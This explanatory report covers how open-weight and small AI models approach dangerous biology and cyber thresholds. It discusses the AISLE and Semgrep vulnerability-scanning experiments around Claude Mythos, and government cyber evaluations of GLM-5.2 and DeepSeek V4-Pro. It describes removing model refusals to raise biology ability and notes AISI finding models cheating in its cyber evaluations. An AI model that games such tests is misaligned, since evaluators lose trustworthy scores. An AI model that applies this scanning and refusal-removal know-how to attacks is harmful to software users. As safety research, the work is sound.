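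METR's study also limited the imagined attacker's budget, so it did not cover retraining by anyone with more resources. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, which a much less capable person could then download.

OpenAI's second reason for releasing the weights was that other open-weight models already had similar biological abilities. On most of its tests, at least one of the three rivals scored close to gpt-oss. The rivals had no extra training and, in OpenAI's own runs, no browser, so the study if anything understates their abilities. But DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 about a trillion, so neither fits on one graphics card. OpenAI compared only scores, and so overlooked that gpt-oss made similar performance on biology tests available on much smaller hardware. Wallace and colleagues also warn that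 small improvements over a series of releases could bring open models to the High threshold without any single release looking like a large step.

### How quickly ability reaches small hardware

Two estimates give a sense of the pace up to the summer of 2025, though neither uses a threshold test.

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimates how large a model has to be to reach a given score. He collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. For each date, he took the models above a given average and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

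This measures parameters, and the computing power used to train or run a model could follow a different trend. Puri published in January 2026, but most of his web references were accessed in May 2025, so the year he studied probably ended around then. The trend at 35% concerns models well behind the best open ones of the time, as the highest average on the leaderboard was 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on such benchmarks.

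Puri then estimates the hardware needed for four kinds of harm: disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He based the scale of each campaign on past cases, such as a network of automated accounts in the Brexit debate, and measured the computing power needed to produce the text, sound or images with models under 30 billion parameters. Ten old data-centre chips, together costing thousands of dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than his upper estimate for any of the campaigns. Puri assumes that the small models are good enough for the job, which he says is not fully proven. The simulations support his argument that limits on computing power won't stop such campaigns, but they have little bearing on High or CB-1 because none of the four harms involves making a pathogen or exploiting a software flaw.

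Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compared open models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 with the best models of any kind. It found that the small models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In one pair from its data, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, in December 2024. Qwen3 30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 53 at the end of July 2025, just under eight months later. The same Qwen model still trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 71% against 75%.

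Epoch AI's comparison ends in August 2025. Its year-end review repeated that the lag was a year or less, and its *Data Insights* series of short analyses includes no newer consumer-hardware estimate between mid-September and 18 November 2026. More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, which have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general capability index, and by 6 to 7 months in cyber, according to its October analysis.

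If the 6-to-12-month lag still held and applied to dangerous abilities, a model running on a gaming card would have matched ChatGPT agent between January and July 2026. It would match GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber, between August 2026 and February 2027, and GPT-6 Astra between March and September 2027. These dates are a rough guide at best. Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the practical lag may be longer. It may be longer still for cyber, because open models of any size trail the frontier by more in cyber than in general.

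### Why small models improve, and what they lose

Part of the gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. Four months later, a model of the same size and family scored 62% after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on outputs from its much larger R1. Those outputs included long chains of reasoning, so the 15-point difference reflects both distillation from a larger model and training to work through a problem before answering.

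Quantization saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At the common 16 bits, the 117 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits, which reduced the file to about 65 gigabytes. It did the later stages of training with the parameters in this form so that the model could adjust to the lower precision. Puri counted model sizes at 16 bits, so any savings from quantization are in addition to his tenfold reduction. Developers also reduce the working memory that a model needs as a text gets longer. Hugging Face describes a design in Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026, that cuts this memory by a factor of 16.

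A small model can also make up for its size by reasoning for longer. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high reasoning settings, and the table gives their scores in per cent at low and high.

| Test | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
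| GPQA Diamond (science questions, no tools) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 35.0 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

Longer reasoning almost closes the gap between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in mathematics and software repair. A gap of nearly nine points remains on the science questions, and the gap on HealthBench grows because the smaller model gains only two points. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without internet access, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly, less than half of gpt-oss-120b's 16.8%, while the closed o4-mini answered 23.4% correctly.

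OpenAI says it expected this, because smaller models hold less knowledge of the world. A likely explanation is that a model can apply one method of reasoning to many problems but must store each fact separately. Two models from one developer are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern is consistent across these tests.

If this holds more widely, model size should matter more in biology than in many narrow cyber tasks. Wallace and colleagues write that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge of the world rather than from reasoning. A small model that lacks a fact will often invent one, and a novice in a laboratory would struggle to notice the error. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b gave a wrong answer 91% of the time.

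Access to outside information reduces this handicap. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, the larger gpt-oss model led the smaller by 4.0 points without tools and 1.7 with them. In the worst-case study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. But using a browser reduces the privacy of running a model at home, and it can't supply knowledge that isn't online, such as the bench experience that TroubleshootingBench tests.

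In cyber, the same browser helped with only 4% of attempts, and the trained model did not try it in 74%. Small models look well suited to self-contained coding problems, where reasoning matters most and the user can check each answer by running it. They look less suited to cyber ranges, where a model has to plan an operation and chain exploits together to reach its goal. On Tau-Bench Retail, which also tests work over several steps with tools, gpt-oss-20b remained 13 points behind the larger gpt-oss model even at the highest setting. OpenAI's definition of High in cyber includes automating whole operations, so a small model could come close on individual skills and still be far from that part of the threshold.

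### The small models of 2026

Muse Glimmer, the clearest recent candidate for an equally thorough study, appears to have no published biological or cyber results, so its distance from the thresholds is unmeasured. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter model on 10 August 2026, a year after gpt-oss. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* page lists a score of 6 on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 12 for open models of similar size. Even a full test of Muse Glimmer would therefore probably understate what the best model that runs on a single card can do. The index has changed since Epoch's comparison, so Muse Glimmer's score can't be compared with Qwen3's 53.

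Meta says the standards in its safety framework apply to all its frontier deployments, open or closed. A model that scores half the median for its size may not count as frontier. Suitable tests are already available. Meta's safety report on its closed model Muse Spark includes SecureBio's tests of virology, human pathogens and molecular biology, and the same three tests were run on gpt-oss-120b in 2025. In its stronger reasoning mode, Muse Spark scored 51.9%, 60.9% and 52.0% on them, close to GPT-5.4's scores. Running these tests on Muse Glimmer, or on a better model of its size, would give the first direct comparison between a 2026 model for home hardware and the closed models of the same year.

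## Small models and the software flaws that Claude Mythos found

The best-known claim that small models can do the work of a restricted frontier model concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

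Within two days of the announcement, AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, reported that small, cheap models reproduced much of Mythos's analysis. Sceptics of Anthropic's account cited the report widely. Whether the report weakens the case for restricting Mythos depends on which part of the work the small models did.

### From searching to exploiting

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working tool that uses it. Finding a vulnerability in an unfamiliar program means searching for the parts worth examining, detecting the flaw, and confirming that it is real. An attacker must then write an exploit, which often has to get past defences designed to keep such flaws from being exploited.

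In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving Mythos a program's source code in an isolated environment and asking it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Mythos first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, guessed at possible flaws, and ran the program to test those guesses. A final copy reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones.

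Others have since used two of the flaws as test cases. One had been in FreeBSD, a free operating system, for 17 years, and let an attacker take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. After working through hundreds of files over several hours, Mythos produced a working exploit without human help. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous flagship, had needed human guidance to exploit the same flaw. The other flaw, 27 years old, let an attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos found it during about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

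Mythos improved on Opus 4.6 most in exploiting flaws. Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the primary reasons for restricting Mythos.

### AISLE's experiment

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reports tests on both flaws. His team took the flawed function, a short passage of code, from each operating system and gave it to eight models. In the FreeBSD test, the team also told the models how the function fitted into the system and which value came from the network. Each model answered in a single call and had no tools, so it could not run any code.

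All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens, roughly a thousandth of the $125 that Anthropic set for Mythos's output. The gpt-oss models could not have memorized the published answer, because OpenAI released them more than seven months before FreeBSD published the flaw on 26 March 2026, a date given in flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*. Some of the eight, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, are not small.

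The OpenBSD flaw depends on subtler arithmetic, and the models' results on it varied widely. Only gpt-oss-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical but labeled the OpenBSD code robust.

After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort's team then ran most of the models on both versions, usually three times each. The models found the flaw in the original code every time, but they also wrongly reported a vulnerability in the corrected code in 13 of 19 runs.

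| Model | Corrected FreeBSD code judged safe | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not tested | C+ |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

Fort concludes that cyber ability is "jagged", meaning that it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price. In a further test that supports him, gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer about a short Java program that looks vulnerable but is safe, while gpt-oss-120b and most of the older Claude and GPT models got it wrong. But each model's OpenBSD grade is based on a single answer, so some of the changes in ranking between tests may be due to chance.

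The prompts also helped the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE's OpenBSD prompt directed the models to the comparison that contains the flaw. Fort acknowledges such hints and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan. He argues that a good system around the model would narrow the search in much the same way.

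### Why false alarms matter

A detector that flags sound code at the same rate as flawed code gives no information about which code is flawed. Let *p* be the share of functions that are flawed, *d* the share of flawed functions that the detector flags, and *f* the share of sound functions that it flags.

*Share of reports that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

When *d* and *f* are equal, the result is just *p*, the chance that a function was flawed before anyone ran the detector. In AISLE's test, *d* and *f* were equal for gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, which flagged both versions every time.

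Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed. A detector that catches every flaw but also flags 70% of sound functions, close to the rate on the corrected code, would produce 10 true reports and 6,993 false ones. The user would have to check about 700 reports for each real flaw, compared with 1,000 functions if they picked at random. The same detector would look fairly useful in a test where half the functions were flawed, because 59% of its reports would be real. To be useful in the larger program, it would need a far lower false-alarm rate. At 1%, about one report in 11 would be real.

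The 70% figure probably makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary code. A corrected function differs from the flawed one by a single check, while most sound functions look much less suspicious. Measuring how many false alarms a model raises in practice would require scanning a large body of code.

Mythos had a large advantage in how it confirmed flaws. For flaws in how a program handles memory, the most common kind in Anthropic's post, a standard tool detects the faulty access when the program runs, so a model can prove the flaw is real by triggering it. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in this way, and every one was real. Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), by the founder of a company that sells code-scanning software, argues that a working exploit also provides proof, so users can ignore flaws the model only imagined. Without such proof,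 Mythos's output still needs checking. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number and ranking of Mythos's findings varied by as much as 30% from run to run.

### Semgrep's experiment

Semgrep objected mainly that AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing the code. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April, tested five models on the same two flaws with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model made eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the flawed function. The table counts attempts in which the model's main finding was at least partly right.

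| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 or 4 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The entry for DeepSeek R1 on the FreeBSD function is uncertain because Semgrep's text reports no successes, while its run-by-run table lists four. R1's score on the OpenBSD function is also generous, since in at least one run it described the problem correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

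With whole files, the models were at least partly right in 3 of 80 attempts and never fully right. With the function alone, they were at least partly right in 63 to 67 of 80, but rarely fully right. Semgrep concludes that none of the models finds the flaws without extremely revealing hints. Its figures suggest a milder conclusion, that showing a model the right function is often enough for a partial answer, even without a description of the flaw.

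Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were flagships, but when given whole files they did about as badly as the two models that Semgrep classes as open-source, so the results do not separate cheap models from expensive ones. The experiment did not include Mythos, so it can't show how the other models compare with it. Eight attempts are also few for this kind of search, because a model that finds a flaw one time in ten would miss it in all eight 43% of the time.

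The scoring was also strict about order. When given the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight attempts, but each time it listed a different problem first. A person with time to read several findings would have reached the right one.

### Scanning whole programs with cheap models

AISLE responded to the complaint about pre-selected code with a simple scanner. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the scanner, which sends every file to a cheap model. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws using worked examples, and reviews its findings over several rounds. The model can search the code for related passages but cannot run it.

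Given the entire 1,653-line FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 attempts, including two of three by gpt-oss-20b and all three by gpt-oss-120b. Given the corrected file, the models wrongly reported the same flaw only once in 18 attempts. That is a great improvement on the first experiment, but the count covers only reports of this flaw, so a model's other false alarms would not count against it.

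Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan covered about 35,000 files, and hundreds of findings remained after the model reviewed them. Coding assistants and people then checked the 30 to 40 most promising. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team had not yet determined. The model fees for all this work came to under $100. However, the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier, and Fort does not claim that it rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

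In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher independently reran the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw Mythos had found. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid. The researcher had to read them all to learn that only one was a real defect, and it was not the Mythos flaw. gpt-oss-20b detected that flaw but marked it as valid in only one of three review rounds, so the scanner dropped it.

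Repeating the scan recovered the flaw, with Gemma detecting it in all 17 further scans of the file and the gpt-oss-20b finding surviving review in 11 of 14. More scans don't reduce the false alarms, so the researcher had the same model check whether an attacker could actually reach each reported flaw. This check cut Gemma's 30 findings to five, which still needed checking by hand. When given the real flaw separately, it kept it five times out of five.

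Larger open models benefit from such systems too. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports replicating Anthropic's findings and discovering new flaws with a purpose-built workflow, using Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1.

### The commercial interests

AISLE sells a system built around AI models, so it profits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. It has since reported better results, including three FreeBSD security advisories in the same release cycle in which Anthropic earned three. AISLE used its full product to get those results, so they provide little evidence of what a small model can do alone. Anthropic sells Mythos to approved customers at five times the token price of Opus 4.6 and gains from a reputation for unmatched ability. Semgrep, which sells conventional code scanning, found that filtering code before giving it to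 a model works better than providing whole files.

None of this makes the measurements wrong. AISLE published its prompts and the models' answers, which let outsiders find the hints and the false alarms. Anthropic's evidence is harder to check because over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched in April, and it withheld their details. But FreeBSD and OpenBSD have fixed the two flaws discussed here, and anyone can examine those.

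### What follows for an autonomous threshold

The studies tested different stages, and only Anthropic's reached the last.

| Study | Searching | Detecting | Confirming | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, Mythos | Whole programs | Yes | By running the program | Working exploits |
| Fort, first study | No, function supplied | Yes | Only a check on corrected code | Discussed in words, not attempted |
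| Semgrep | Within one file, or none | Yes | No | No |
| Fort, scanner | Every file in a kernel | Yes | Model review, then people | No |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | Yes | Model review, then a person | No |

Fort asked seven of the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible answers, and some proposed ways around a constraint that Mythos also had to overcome. Nobody ran the proposals, and Fort says the experiment does not show that open models can turn the flaw into an attack by themselves.

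OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds both cover exploiting flaws as well as finding them, and an autonomous attack fails if any stage fails. If a small model detected a flaw two times in three but built a working exploit one time in a hundred, it would complete both steps about once in 150 attempts, not counting attempts spent on false leads. The AISLE results are therefore evidence that small models have part of the ability behind these thresholds, but not that any has reached one.

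Direct tests of exploitation in spring 2026 point to a wide gap between Mythos and even its nearest rivals. On ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos gained full control of the target program for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard tools, though one did so twice with a proprietary system. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 exploit-building tasks, Mythos succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw and Opus 4.6 on 15. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, but Mythos could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

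Cheap detection is still useful to a skilled attacker, who could scan a large program for under $100, check the best leads and write the exploit by hand. OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly leave out this kind of help to experts.

AISLE's argument about systems also applies to threshold tests. A developer that gave its model a whole file and a one-line prompt, as Semgrep did, could easily conclude that the model can't find serious flaws, even though it could with a few added steps. Testers need to give a cheap model a good scanner, repeated attempts and the freedom to run code before they rule it out. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos's level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Large open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 are more likely to reach that level by then than models that fit on one graphics card.

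## GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 in government cyber tests

The largest open-weight models come much closer to the frontier than those that fit on one graphics card. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have measured how close the largest models come in cybersecurity. Neither sells AI models, and each runs the same tests on open and closed models.

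In July 2026, government testers published results for three Chinese models. DeepSeek had released V4-Pro around April, and Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. GLM-5.2 has the clearest link to a capability threshold, because on short tasks it matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. It trailed the frontier by more on a long simulated attack than on the short tasks.

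### Short tasks and one long attack

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. One test had 70 narrow tasks in skills such as cryptography, reverse engineering, exploiting vulnerabilities and attacking web applications. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them.

| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
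|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model made five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score is the average success rate. AISI keeps the tasks private, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

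The long attack took place on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded the average number of steps completed.

| Open-weight model | Match on narrow tasks | Lag | Match on the range | Lag |
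|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI summarizes these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but that leaves out V4-Pro's result on the range. V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the best cyber models of the time. V4-Pro therefore trails the frontier by more than seven months on that test.

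GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the range with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI can't tell from these records whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or could no longer keep a long plan going. AISI also treats the range as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results.

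The limit of 2.5 million tokens could have understated the closed models' lead if they gain more from a large token budget than open models do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task let one recent frontier model go from tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes to tasks that take about four hours. To check whether the limit had affected the comparison, AISI repeated it with 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

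With 70 tasks, an average success rate near 50% has a margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points either way. Comparing models on the same tasks narrows this somewhat. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept up with the two reference models at all four levels, but the expert level had only eight tasks, so the margin of error there is about 35 points.

AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it expects that its scores slightly underestimate them. In the same month, AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If some models cheated more successfully than others, their scores would overstate their skill by more.

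### The threshold lag for High

On the narrow tasks, the threshold lag is 131 days, from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 to the release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The lag for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest tier, is at most 154 days, so GLM-5.2, a rival's free model, may have reached the threshold first.

The range result weakens the conclusion that GLM-5.2 belongs at High. A model can reach High by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of 32, so it did not automate the whole operation, even though the network had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. The case for High therefore depends on its ability to find and exploit flaws. AISI's narrow tasks test that ability in self-contained exercises, where the model doesn't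 have to find its way around a large real program first.

The reference model is also different on the range, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for Opus 4.5 to reach, so this result can't be used to measure a threshold lag. The same is true of every model V4-Pro matched.

Running GPT-5.3-Codex on the range would help to settle this. AISI's written findings compare GLM-5.2's performance on the range only with that of Claude models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the institute's cyber data on models released up to April 2026 and lists GPT-5.3-Codex as tested on narrow tasks but not on the range. GPT-5.3-Codex might also have stalled early. If so, the range would not distinguish GLM-5.2 from the model that OpenAI treated as High, but the result would also suggest that OpenAI was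 more cautious than necessary.

So a developer as cautious as OpenAI was in February could hardly have ruled out that GLM-5.2 had reached the High cyber threshold, though the tests don't establish that it has.

The two models still differ greatly in practice. OpenAI had to protect GPT-5.3-Codex with safeguards, whereas AISI reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of the open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI still completed the tests.

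### What the same money buys

Both open models cost less to run than the closed models they matched. AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices.

| Closed and open model | 100-million-token range run | Task that both solved every time |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

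AISI rented the open models from other hosting companies, so its bills may have differed. Opus cost $85 for 100 million tokens, or 85 cents per million on average, far below its list price of $25 per million output tokens. This is probably because most of the tokens in a long run are earlier text that the model rereads, which is billed at a discount.

V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per task, compared with 71 times cheaper for a full cyber range run. The per-task gap may be smaller because V4-Pro used more tokens to solve each task, or because the discount on repeated text matters less in shorter runs. The per-task costs cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt. These are the easier ones for V4-Pro, so the figures give little idea of what it costs to use the model on tasks at the edge of its ability.

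GLM-5.2 is only modestly cheaper than Opus. One Opus run on the range costs $85, which would pay for just under two runs of GLM-5.2 or about 71 runs of V4-Pro. V4-Pro's low price raises the question of whether many attempts could make up for a weaker model.

As an illustration, suppose that each V4-Pro run had a 2% chance of completing the whole attack, independently of the others. With *p* as the chance of success in one run and *n* as the number of runs:

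*Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98⁷¹ ≈ 76%*

The calculation depends entirely on the 2% figure, which is invented. AISI reports no completed run by V4-Pro. If the model gets stuck at the same step every time, *p* is zero, and more runs would add cost without producing a success. Ten runs are too few to distinguish a zero chance from a 2% chance, because a model with a 2% chance would fail all ten about 82% of the time.

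AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed, falls at first as testers allow longer attempts, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs in which the model has made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve. The cost per success can't be calculated for a model that never succeeds, however cheap its runs are.

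Repeated attempts also seem to help less on this kind of task than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model's environment keeps changing as it acts. That part of their study did not include cyber tasks, but a network attack is clearly a task of the second type. On "The Last Ones", AISI found that no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an attacker could not save money by cutting runs short. This hardly matters for V4-Pro, because 71 full-length runs cost no more than one run of Opus.

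An attacker could try to get past a common sticking point by using different models. The security blog dualuse tested V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2's predecessor, on ten exercises in which a model had to find and exploit a flaw. The two models approached the exercises differently, and their combined successes matched those of Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that 71 runs spread over several cheap models would help an attacker more than 71 runs of V4-Pro alone. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a small tester and only ten exercises, which were much shorter than a 32-step attack in which one model would have to pick up where another had stopped.

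### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the model's cyber ability using other tests. It puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It tested the closed models without their system-level safeguards, so the table shows their underlying ability rather than what the public can get from them. Each score is a percentage with its standard error, and a 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide as the standard error range.

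| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Not tested | About 32, estimated from part of the test |

CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and rewards each stage of building an exploit, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. CAISI reports the share of 16 progress markers that a model collects across all the flaws, so GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% does not mean that it fully exploited a fifth of the flaws.

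GLM-5.2 is clearly behind all three closed models on ExploitBench. On CTF-Archive it trails Opus 4.8 by nine points, with a standard error of about four points on the difference, so the gap is only slightly larger than chance would readily explain.

None of the closed models in the table is Opus 4.6. CAISI arrives at that match by combining the results of several cyber tests, including two older ones, into one ability score per model. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty:

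*Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it would solve it about 91% of the time. This method lets CAISI compare models that were not all given the same tests.

The method works less well for a model with uneven skills. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but worse on the long attack, and a single ability score can't represent both results. None of the cyber tests that CAISI combined is a cyber range, so CAISI's result supports AISI's finding on narrow tasks but provides little evidence about whether GLM-5.2 can carry out an attack from start to finish.

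Irregular found the same pattern as AISI. According to its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 showed about the same technical depth as Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on self-contained tasks, but was less reliable. It solved none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which those three closed models did better. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but then failed to build on that progress in later steps. It also solved none of Irregular's open-ended research problems on real targets.

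Irregular concludes that the main weakness is sustaining a long attack rather than the sophistication of the techniques. AISI left open why the model stalled at step 11, and this finding favours the explanation that it loses track during long tasks. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reads AISI's results more broadly in his newsletter *Import AI 465*, where he suspects that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has a commercial interest in this view, but Irregular's results are consistent with it.

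GLM-5.2 looked stronger in other tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as leading US models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Neither task requires a long attack, so these results don't conflict with those from AISI and Irregular.

Z.ai published no cyber results, but it claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability is between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. This gap is a good reason to give private tests such as AISI's more weight than public ones.

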